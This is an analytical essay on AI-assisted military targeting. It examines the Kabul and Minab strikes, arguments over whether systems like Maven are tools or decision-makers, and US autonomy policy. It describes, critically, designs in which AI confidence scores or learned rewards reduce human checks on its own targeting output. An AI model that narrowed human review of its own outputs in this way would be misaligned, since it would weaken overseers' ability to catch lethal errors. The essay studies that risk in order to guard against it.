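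McKenzie told reporters that "this was not a rushed strike", but also that the cell had no time to study the pattern of life. The cell spent eight hours following the car and comparing its movements with reports of a plot, but never discovered that one of the stops was an aid group's office. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls this a remarkable failure, since American forces had been in Kabul for twenty years. A list of aid offices might have led someone to question whether a man who spent the morning at one was a suicide bomber.

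The threat was real, and the next day attackers fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound where the surveillance had begun. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later acknowledged that the cell had never tracked the car it should have been looking for, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021). McKenzie admitted that the cell, with limited resources, had watched nobody else as closely as Ahmadi.

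### What the inspector general found

The defence secretary asked Said, an inspector general, to examine the strike because he was outside the chain of command responsible for it. Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. The official summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), gives the causes as "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and interpret evidence in ways that fit an existing belief. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said found no violation of law and described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

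Said thought the intelligence was probably sound and that the original mistake was the cell's inference that it referred to that particular house and car.

The cell also failed to see who was in the courtyard. It reported two adult men, one inside the car and one outside. Said's team found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, although Said told reporters that this was "100% not obvious" and that nobody noticed at the time. According to Just Security, Said later told The New York Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before the launch. Just Security asks why, after two decades of criticism about strikes that killed children, the cell had no trained person assigned to look for them.

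Some people who could have challenged the cell were elsewhere. The teams operating the surveillance aircraft could add information only through a secure chat, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The CIA was watching the car with its own drone and saw children moments before impact, but its warning did not reach the cell in time. According to The Truth International, Said thought better communication might have raised more doubts but would not necessarily have prevented the strike.

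The summary recommends that forces carrying out urgent strikes in cities adopt procedures to reduce confirmation bias, share information better during an operation, and review how they check for civilians before firing. One way to reduce the bias is to appoint a "red team" to argue against the prevailing view. Said also proposed this, but Just Security asked why the military was not already doing it. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that earlier investigations had made the same recommendations many times. In 2022 the Pentagon promised training on cognitive bias and new staff to assess civilian harm.

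Said's published findings do not mention AI. The full report is classified, as is a later Pentagon review, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022). On the public evidence, people formed the mistaken belief themselves, and a cell of specialists failed to correct it over eight hours. An AI system could therefore improve a cell's work in some respects and still leave it prone to the same failure.

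### Which pauses AI removes

AI is now used before anyone in the cell has identified a target. Detection software can spot a vehicle or a person in the video, so the cell does not have to wait for an analyst to do it. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that the command often left information unexamined for lack of analysts, so he supports using AI to help select targets.

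Tracking software follows a marked vehicle from frame to frame. It can save the minutes that analysts would otherwise spend finding a car again after it passes under a bridge. However, having to find the car again also gave analysts a reason to ask how they knew it was the right one.

When the cell chooses a weapon, Maven ranks the aircraft and munitions, so the cell doesn't have to wait for a weapons specialist to compare them. The cell can then send the order from the same screen instead of calling or messaging another desk, where a colleague might have asked a question before passing it on.

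Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that time is the most compelling measure of AI's value in targeting. Crifasi also thinks software that pairs weapons with targets could "eliminate human-introduced error in the target vetting process". Such software could prevent arithmetic mistakes or the choice of an aircraft without enough fuel, but the Kabul cell did not make that kind of mistake. Ahmadi's car really was a white Corolla, and good software would have labelled it correctly, followed it all day and recommended a suitable missile without showing that the jugs held water.

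Crifasi also wants doctrine to specify when a human must intervene, and opposes targeting software that cannot explain its results. An explanation would have helped in Kabul only if it had shown how much depended on the first stop. If software had made that first link, automation bias could have made the cell even less likely to question it.

Detection software might have helped more in the last two minutes. It can search every frame for people, including a child whom busy analysts would miss, as an early version of Maven did when it found a person hiding in bushes during the raid in Somalia. For this to help, the cell would have to set the software to look for civilians as well as the car, and leave enough time before launch for someone to act on an alert.

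The same applies to late intelligence. In Kabul, the report that the attack had been put off until the next day arrived while the cell could still have waited. If AI had cut even a few minutes from the sequence, the missile might already have been in the air when the report arrived.

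## What makes an AI system a tool or a decision-maker

Officials who call AI a tool usually start from the fact that an officer still has to order the attack, however much time AI saves the strike cell. In June 2026, for example, a Pentagon official said that an AI tool's operator and the chain of command are responsible for using it lawfully, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

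The power to refuse an attack achieves little, however, if the officer cannot tell when to use it. A fuller version of the argument has five premises:

1. The system only informs, and people hold the authority to attack.
2. The people who review its output can check it against information it did not supply.
3. They are disposed to disagree with it when it is wrong.
4. They have time to do so.
5. They can refuse an attack, and sometimes do.

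Therefore, the system remains a tool.

The argument needs all five premises. The first is about who has the power, and the other four are about whether those people can use it well. An officer who has an hour but no other source of evidence can only look at the same picture for longer, and four seconds per target is too little time to read even excellent evidence. The conclusion also holds only for a particular system in a particular unit. The same software could be a tool in a headquarters that approves five attacks a day and something closer to a decision-maker in one that approves five hundred.

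Premise 1 looks the most likely of the five to be true, but evidence that people hold the authority is not evidence that the system only informs, or vice versa.

### Formal authority

Formal authority is the power, under law and military orders, to approve or refuse an attack. In American forces, the target engagement authority has this power and decision-support software does not. David Deptula, a retired general who was the main planner of the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that "the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling" it. The kill chain is the process of finding and striking a target. Deptula bases the distinction on whether commanders and operators keep appropriate judgement over the use of force. Ross Coffman, another retired general, gave an example of AI control in which a weapon fires automatically when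 its AI sensor detects movement.

There is a good case for treating AI that recommends targets as a tool. Staff officers have always collected the evidence, ranked the targets and recommended some of them, and this has not made them the decision-makers. The commander sets the priorities, can send a list back, and answers for the result. All of that can stay the same if software takes over some of the staff's work.

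Formal authority also has practical effects. An officer can pause every attack after a mistake, and aircrews will not fly without an order. If a fault made the software nominate every bus in a city as a target, the officer would presumably notice and reject the nominations.

The comparison between an AI system and a human staff has limits. A commander can ask an intelligence officer how they reached a conclusion, and the officer's career may depend on the answer. Different officers also tend to make different mistakes, while one model can repeat the same mistake for every target of a certain type. The larger problem is that an officer has the same formal authority whether they study a target for an hour or approve it in five seconds, so knowing who had authority doesn't show how carefully they reviewed the target.

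### Effective influence

A system has effective influence over an attack if a different output, with everything else the same, would have changed the outcome. Suppose software labels a truck as a missile launcher and a strike cell destroys it. The software had effective influence if the cell would have left the truck alone had it been labeled a drilling rig. It had no effective influence if a drone crew had already watched the truck fire a missile, because the cell would have attacked whatever the label was.

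Whether an AI system is a tool or a decision-maker is better judged by comparing how people respond to its correct and incorrect outputs than by whether it influences them. Radar and scouts' reports also change what commanders do, and that alone does not make them decision-makers. If people follow the system's correct target labels and catch the incorrect ones, they are treating the labels as evidence. If they follow incorrect labels as often as correct ones, the labels determine the decision, regardless of who signs the order.

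Premise 1 is less independent than it looks. If "only informs" refers only to formal authority, the premise is true of systems like Maven but gives little support to the conclusion. If it means that people evaluate the output before acting on it, they need the information, disposition and time to do so, and the premise therefore depends on premises 2 to 5.

### A map, a list and a button

Software can draw a box around each vehicle on a map, much as Maven does for potential targets. An analyst can delete a box around a tractor and may notice a vehicle the software missed. In this case the software informs people in the ordinary sense. But if the map covers a whole province, nobody will search all the ground between the boxes, so the analyst can still remove false detections but will rarely find missed vehicles.

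A ranked list can have a more serious version of this problem. Suppose software ranks 500 people by how likely each is to be an enemy fighter, and the staff have time to read only the top 50 files. They read those files carefully and approve 30 people as targets. If a small change in the scoring had swapped the people ranked 41 to 50 with those ranked 51 to 60, the staff would have read ten different files. If they approved those at the same rate, about six of the 30 targets would be different.

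The staff in this example never deferred to the software. They refused 20 of the 50 files they read, and they could have had independent evidence, scepticism and plenty of time for every file. But they had no say over which 50 they read. So premises 2 to 5 could all be true of the files people see while the software largely determines who is at risk. Israel's Lavender system ranks people in a broadly similar way.

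Any ordering of the list would determine whose files the staff read, and alphabetical order would be a much worse way to find fighters. It therefore matters whether a person chose the ranking criterion and understands it. If a commander orders the staff to look first at people who operate rocket launchers, and the software finds them, the ranking carries out the commander's priority. If the score comes from a pattern in phone and address records that nobody on the staff can explain, the software has in effect set the priority. The staff could learn something about that priority by also reading a random sample of the other 450 files.

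The third example is a screen that shows one target, one weapon and a button marked "approve". Both an officer who reopens the target folder each time and the Maven user who recalled accepting one conclusion after another could use this screen, so its design cannot show how much influence the recommendation has.

Nor can the approval rate. Imagine that three officers each review the same 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong.

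| Officer | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each one successfully | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects a tenth regardless of quality | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The first two officers have the same approval rate, but only the first is correcting the software. An official who says that people reject one recommendation in ten could be describing either of them. Telling them apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters can plant errors and count how often people accept them, but a force at war may learn of an error only after the strike, if at all.

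### Software that chooses which steps people check

Software that sets how much people review is harder to classify. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College propose such a system in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They expect a major war to produce thousands of targets a day, and worry that real targets would escape while false ones waited in a queue for an analyst.

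For each target, the controller combines the detection software's confidence that it has found a particular type of target with the risk tolerance that the commander sets on a dial. It does this with fuzzy logic, which lets a number belong partly to two categories instead of falling on one side of a sharp cutoff.

In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". That gives four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The designers write a rule for every combination, assigning 0 for minimum human involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. The controller then takes the weighted average. Human involvement is at the minimum if the average is below 0.25 and at the maximum if it is above 0.75. If the designers had assigned moderate involvement to three of the combinations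 and maximum to the fourth, the average would be 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.625, so human involvement for that target would be moderate.

At the maximum setting, a person must verify the output of every step before the target moves on. At the moderate setting, a person inspects a step only if the software's confidence or its risk assessment fails to meet a strict threshold. At the minimum setting, AI finds the target, chooses the weapon and checks for danger to civilians and friendly forces without anyone verifying the results. An officer then reviews the information and gives or refuses final authorisation, which the design always reserves for humans.

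Formal authority is the same at all three settings, but effective influence differs. At the minimum setting, the officer who authorises the attack may be the first person to look at the target, and mostly sees material that AI has produced.

Lowrance and colleagues have reasonable arguments for this. The commander chooses the level of risk and can set it much lower in a crowded city than in open country. They also want analysts to spot-check images without cues from the AI, which would help find targets it missed.

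A serious weakness is that the detection software's own confidence score helps determine whether anyone checks its detections. The paper warns that a classifier is likely to make mistakes on images unlike those in its training data, such as half-hidden vehicles in winter if it was trained on exposed ones in summer. Neural networks can also assign very high confidence scores to wrong answers about unfamiliar images. A false detection with a high score would then get the fewest checks.

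Lowrance and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn how much human involvement to require from rewards and penalties based on whether people had to correct it. If overworked officers approved nearly everything, the software would record few corrections and could learn to ask for even fewer checks. The paper only proposes this design and leaves experiments with it to future work.

It does fit an earlier prediction by Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*. They expected that if AI helped soldiers effectively, pressure to use more of it would gradually move people into a supervisory role and finally leave them with only an off switch. With this controller, a commander could make part of that shift by turning a dial.

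### Control spread across many people

The examples above focus on the people who review the output shortly before an attack. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that this focus is too narrow, because human control in a modern force is spread across the whole targeting process. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud never sees the target. Much of the control over that attack came earlier, from the people who vetted the intelligence, estimated the civilian harm and approved the target. If the pilot alone had to exercise all the control, much ordinary bombing would not count as being under human control, with or without AI.

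van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, develop a similar view at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They refer to an analysis that divides the chain of decisions into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack, and conclude that there is no single moral decision-maker. They also distinguish control by when people exercise it. A commander who forbids attacks near a clinic on Monday has prior control over what happens on Wednesday, and a cell that holds its fire on Wednesday because patients are leaving has real-time control. Prior control allows more time to think, but real-time control can use more accurate information. They recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

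The best defence of premise 1 is probably that the officer who presses "approve" is one of many people with some control, including whoever tested the software, set its priorities and confirmed its labels. Even a hurried approval may be acceptable if others have already done the checking.

The protection gained by spreading control across several stages depends on those stages being reasonably independent. If one AI system detects the target, ranks it and proposes the weapon, a mistake in detection can pass through all the later stages. Each person may also assume that somebody else checked the original detection, so ten people could take part in an attack that rested on one unexamined label. When AI enters several stages, spreading control across them provides less protection than it did when different people did the work at each one.

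### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and researchers often use the phrase "meaningful human control" for a standard that requires more than a person's signature. The phrase has no single accepted definition. In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that lacked such control.

According to van Diggelen and colleagues, meaningful human control means that people, not machines, make all moral decisions. These are decisions that affect human values such as physical safety or privacy, and people need enough time, information and awareness of the situation to make them. A machine may carry out a decision that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does after launch. It is harder to tell whether an unmanned boat that attacks any vessel it classifies as a threat is only carrying out a human decision, because its instructions leave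 it some room for interpretation.

Their definition also excludes any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would rule out even the map with boxes around vehicles, since the boxes are meant to influence what people do. The researchers note that software which sorts contacts into friendly and hostile could lead people later in the chain to use force. A workable standard would have to allow influence only where people are able to evaluate it. This would require much more than formal authority, but it would also be harder to apply, because an inspector would have to know how a unit works as well as what its orders contain.

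### How decision support compares with an autonomous weapon

People who defend decision support often contrast it with autonomous weapons, as Deptula and Coffman do. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank can attack the bus without any further human input, so the risk is direct. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, the risk is indirect, because harm occurs only if people act on it. On this point the comparison favours decision support, since someone has a chance to catch the mistake before an attack.

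An autonomous weapon operates when a force carries out a mission, but decision-support software can also help to set objectives, build the target list and choose weapons. The decision to use force can begin at any of these points. Blanchard and Bruun, citing Ekelhof, note that these phases also overlap and repeat. An error made in a target list long before any attack takes place could therefore affect hundreds of attacks.

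The main legal concern with an autonomous weapon is whether its user can foresee and control what it will do, while with decision support it is whether people rely too heavily on the software when they make legal assessments. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias could turn a person into a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations. If that person would never notice a bus misidentified as a target, their review would only delay the strike by a few seconds, and the indirect risk from decision support would be almost the same as the direct risk from an autonomous weapon.

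The researchers conclude that the distinction can blur in practice, depending on how a force uses the systems. They don't think this settles how states should regulate decision support. States could include it in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach, and the researchers consider each option defensible.

### The offloading argument

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that decision support can pose a problem that autonomous weapons largely avoid. People who use software to process intelligence, for example by translating intercepted calls, hand over some analytical work but still have to decide whom to attack. Software that recommends targets can let its users hand over that decision as well, including the moral burden of choosing who might die. Even if people formally keep the whole decision, the way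 a screen presents a recommendation can predispose them to accept it.

An autonomous weapon can leave the choice with a person. Suppose a commander decides to destroy an enemy's air-defence radars and launches a missile that can find them within a set area. The missile selects the particular radar, but the commander has chosen the kind of target, the place and the time. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, calls systems used in this way "will-extending" and argues that people can control them and remain responsible even if nobody supervises the final attack. The main concern is then whether the missile reliably attacks only radars. By contrast, an officer who had no view about a target until a recommendation appeared may have contributed very little to the decision.

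The argument is strongest against the claim that a system must be a tool because it cannot fire, since software can affect a human decision without controlling a weapon. But the argument has limits on both sides. An autonomous weapon ordered to destroy any enemy vehicle in a province over the next week would leave its commander much less of the choice than the radar missile does.

The difference between processing intelligence and recommending targets is also small. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of software can make exactly the same mistakes, and say they differ in the significance of their output. Yet if a unit has orders to attack hostile vehicles, the label "hostile" works much like a recommendation. In Kabul, the crucial mistake was an inference about who used a compound, which nobody would have called a recommendation to kill Ahmadi.

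Commanders have long delegated parts of these decisions to their staff. When they do, another person has at least considered whether to attack, but when they delegate to software, nobody may have. Wood and colleagues show how this could happen, but finding out how often it does would require experiments and wartime evidence.

They argue more broadly that an objection to one military AI system may not apply to another. Premise 1 likewise is reasonable for a map whose labels an analyst can check, but doubtful for a ranking that nobody can explain or a controller that reduces human checks. A single platform such as Maven has many functions, so calling the whole platform a tool ignores these differences.

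### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main U.S. policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers the design, testing, purchase and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not give "appropriate" a fixed meaning.

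US policy allows autonomous weapons, but three senior officials must approve most new ones before formal development and again before a force can use them. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Some systems are exempt, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks.

The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said the directive keeps a human "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version contained neither that phrase nor that requirement. The 2023 version also permits autonomous weapons, so it does not require a human to select every target.

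The directive probably does not cover most decision-support systems, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that ranks targets and sends the results to a headquarters seems to fit that exclusion. But the directive arguably covers a platform like Maven, because a user can order a strike from the same screen and the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include equipment related to the weapon.

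Even if the directive did apply, decision support would probably count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system. That category includes systems that alert operators to possible targets or prioritise targets that operators have selected, provided the operator controls the decision to select them. Semi-autonomous systems do not need the senior review, but they do need realistic testing, screens that trained operators can readily understand, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Those requirements could make it easier for reviewers to notice a mistake, but the directive does not impose them on decision support.

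The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, which leaves a further gap. If software picks one truck out of 10,000 vehicles and an officer presses "approve", it is debatable whether the software or the officer identified the target. The directive protects the operator's control over the decision but does not specify how much the operator must know about the truck.

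CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects the whole kill chain as a weapon system itself, which would require new definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller update that would make the existing definitions more precise. It argues that people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

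### Whether the directive changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

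The deadline was 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version since.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that US Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. American commanders already have that authority when they use decision support. A law meant to limit the influence of a ranking or an approve button would also have to address what information reviewers can see besides the system's output and how long they have to examine it.

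## Whether reviewers have information the system did not supply

Premise 2 requires that reviewers can check an AI system's output against information the system did not supply. On a targeting board, analysts, lawyers, weapons specialists and a commander all consider the target, but they may still depend on very little evidence. If they all work from one file and the file is wrong, each of them is likely to miss the same mistake.

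### Why extra reviewers may add little

Suppose a force nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. One might be a school that the target file describes as a barracks. Five people review every target, any of them can stop an attack, and each catches half the errors.

Suppose five reviewers in turn check 50 wrong targets, and each has an even chance of catching any one of them. If their checks are independent, that chance stays the same for errors that earlier reviewers missed. The first reviewer lets about 25 wrong targets through, the second lets through about half of those, and so on. About two pass all five reviews (50 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 1.6).

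Now suppose all five reviewers depend on the same data. The file reveals 25 of the 50 errors, perhaps because the coordinates don't match the photograph, and every reviewer catches them. Nothing in the file reveals the other 25, so every reviewer misses them. Each person still catches half the errors, but 25 wrong targets pass, as many as if only one person had looked. A force that measured only how often each reviewer catches errors would record 50% in both cases.

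Most real reviews probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose reviewers can't detect 20 of the 50 errors from the file, and each reviewer has a five in six chance of catching each of the other 30. Two reviewers would miss about one of those 30, leaving almost nothing that more reviewers could catch. The 20 hidden errors would all pass whether the force used five reviewers or fifty. If one of the five checked this week's satellite images instead of the file and caught half of the hidden errors, about ten would pass.

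| Who reviews the 1,000 targets | Wrong targets that pass |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 |
| Five people whose checks are independent | About 2 |
| Five people with the same file, which hides 25 errors | 25 |
| Five people with the same file, which hides 20 errors | About 20 |
| Four of those people, and one with new satellite images | About 10 |

Independent reviewers can also stop correct targets, which the table doesn't show. If each of five independent reviewers wrongly stopped 5% of the 950 correct targets, together they would stop about 215. Many of those folders would only go back for more work, but someone would have to do it, possibly during a war.

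Shared data has caused this kind of failure before. In May 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a Yugoslav military supply agency. The target had gone through several reviews, but none of the databases the reviewers used had the embassy's correct location.

An AI system often reads the same databases as the people who check it. An officer who doubts one of Maven's recommendations might look the building up in the official target database, but if Maven took the target from that database, the entry will agree with the recommendation. Premise 2 therefore has to require that reviewers have information with a different origin from the information the system used, not just information from outside the software.

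### The school beside the base

The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, tested this in practice. The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, was in a building that had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Its pupils included the children of Guard officers and children from local families.

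Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. They also show that the old watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Other newspapers give slightly different dates for some changes, but all of them place the separation from the base years before the war.

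The war began on Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day. Bombs started falling on Tehran at about 9.40 am, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. One father picked up his son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. In testimony collected by the conflict-monitoring group Airwars (2026), a teacher who survived said that the first missile hit the school steps at around 11.16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said that the second missile struck the area where staff had taken pupils to shelter in a prayer room.

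The missiles also hit the base. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings in the compound, so the school was apparently one of several aiming points in a planned attack. Airwars counts at least two missiles on the school and an adjacent pharmacy, while Just Security counts three on the compound.

Investigators and journalists identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. The Washington Post (2026) noted that only a few American allies have Tomahawks, and that neither Iran nor Israel does. NPR (2026) reported that by 11 March the Pentagon had opened a formal inquiry into how the mistake happened, not whether the United States had made it. But President Trump has said he does not think the strike was American, and the government has not formally accepted responsibility.

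Public evidence shows that the building was a school, that it looked like one from above, and that an American missile almost certainly destroyed it.

### How many people died

Published death tolls range from about 156 to more than 180, partly because sources differ on what the figure of 168, given by Iran's authorities in the first days, covers. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports it as the total number of dead. But CNN's Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, cite state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in total. Early official figures were also internally inconsistent. On 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren, but its figures for boys and girls add up to 120.

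| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March, as relayed by Amnesty International | 168 | Everyone killed |
| Iranian state media, as relayed by Cohen and colleagues | 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April, as relayed by Airwars | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month foetus |
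| Airwars' own count | 157 to 168 | At least 157 people identified by name, including 123 children |

The lower figures are more reliable. The prosecutor announced 156 as a correction to the earlier 168, after DNA tests on many of the remains. A government that wanted to exaggerate would have had little reason to lower the number. Airwars started from names and looked for sources other than the prosecutor for each one. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

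### Why the explanation depends on anonymous officials

How the school became a target is much less certain, because the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry on 23 October. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the inquiry and chose an Air Force general from outside the command to run it. The general submitted the findings in April. On 19 May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

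CNN's Cohen found that another review had not taken place either (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. It completed the first two within a week, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts usually drawn from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July.

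A US official told Cohen the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, because the investigators needed to be independent of any agency that might have had a role in the strike. This is reasonable, since the DIA reportedly supplied the wrong label for the building and would have been reviewing its own work. But the inquiry's report then went to Central Command, which had carried out the strike. Cohen's sources said the command showed the interview findings to only a handful of officers, although its commanders were still attacking targets in Iran and could have learned from the mistake.

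Most of what follows comes from unnamed people who described the inquiry or the targeting process to journalists. Several news organisations give similar accounts, which is somewhat reassuring, but they may have spoken to the same few officials. Counting their articles as separate confirmations would repeat the error of counting the five reviewers with one file as five independent checks.

### An old label and a note in another system

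The DIA helps develop targets and oversees the main American target database. People briefed on the inquiry's early findings told The New York Times that the agency's "target coding" labelled the school building a military target when it reached Central Command. Newser relays a different version, in which the building was listed as a factory, possibly because someone confused it with a nearby arms depot. In both versions, targeting staff used a record that misidentified a building that had been a school for years.

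That record was probably in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and which people still update largely by hand. It gives each installation a reference number from a worldwide catalogue called the Basic Encyclopedia. The essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests that the whole naval compound received a number while the school building was still part of it. If so, the building may have kept the compound's military status after the fence went up, without anyone deciding that the school was a target.

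At least one analyst noticed the change. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in June that the analyst had recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. A Russian site republished her article as *Обо всем знали* (2026) and credited it to The Wall Street Journal. One of Manson's sources dated the note to 2019. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before and that target developers did not know of it.

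According to Manson, staff then checked the site several times over the following years without correcting the database. The details of those checks are not public. The New York Times had reported that the targeting staff were using seven-year-old images. A person who compared the entry with an old image, or only confirmed its coordinates, could have approved it each time in good faith. If that happened, the later checks added about as much protection as the fourth and fifth reviewers in the worked example.

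The analyst's note is also evidence that premise 2 can be false even when the right information exists. The US military had held a correct description of the building, written by one of its analysts, for about seven years, but the people reviewing the target list in February 2026 effectively did not have it.

### The state of the target databases

Gaps like the one at Minab have also occurred elsewhere. Manson found that at least two of the databases in which analysts record what they see in images have never been connected to the official one. A former senior intelligence official recalled that in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria was 10 to 20 years out of date, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old targets there, and updating the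 most important information alone took more than a year.

The Pentagon intends to replace MIDB with MARS, a system that uses machine learning and needs less manual entry. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the transition is years late, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In April 2026, after the strike, the Pentagon revised an unpublished targeting document that Manson saw. In the revised version, the Pentagon acknowledged that no single solution had emerged for connecting the many systems involved, and called on staff to share standardised intelligence and stop relying on local databases.

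The no-strike list had similar problems. Wes Bryant, the former strike controller who disputed reports about Talon Anvil, joined a Pentagon office for civilian protection in 2024. He told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped when the defence secretary cut the office. A missing entry on this list is especially dangerous because reviewers use it to catch mistakes in the target database. If neither record shows a school, a reviewer who checks both will think two sources agree.

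Target data gets old because rechecking it takes analysts away from more urgent work. A very large number of buildings in Iran might matter in a war, and most will never become relevant. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, the military reportedly added hundreds of new locations to its lists of possible targets in the weeks before the war, and staff had to review those as well as the old ones. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

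### Warnings that the data was old

According to Common Dreams' summary of a CNN report from 7 July, three sources said that senior commanders were alerted in advance that the intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said that the commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

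The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave further details from the same report in an article by 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. The Iranian entries in both MIDB and MARS were marked as needing an update before use. Senior officials were pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts began with those that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, were still out of date when the attack began. CNN also found an image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, in which many people appeared to be playing in the school's yard.

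Updating the launchers first made some sense, because they move, which makes old locations useless, and they could have killed American troops that day. But this order of work does not reflect the risk to civilians. The use of a building in a town can change completely over ten years while its coordinates stay accurate. The commanders could also have left such targets off the first day's list until someone had looked at a new image, since a building on a naval base would not move.

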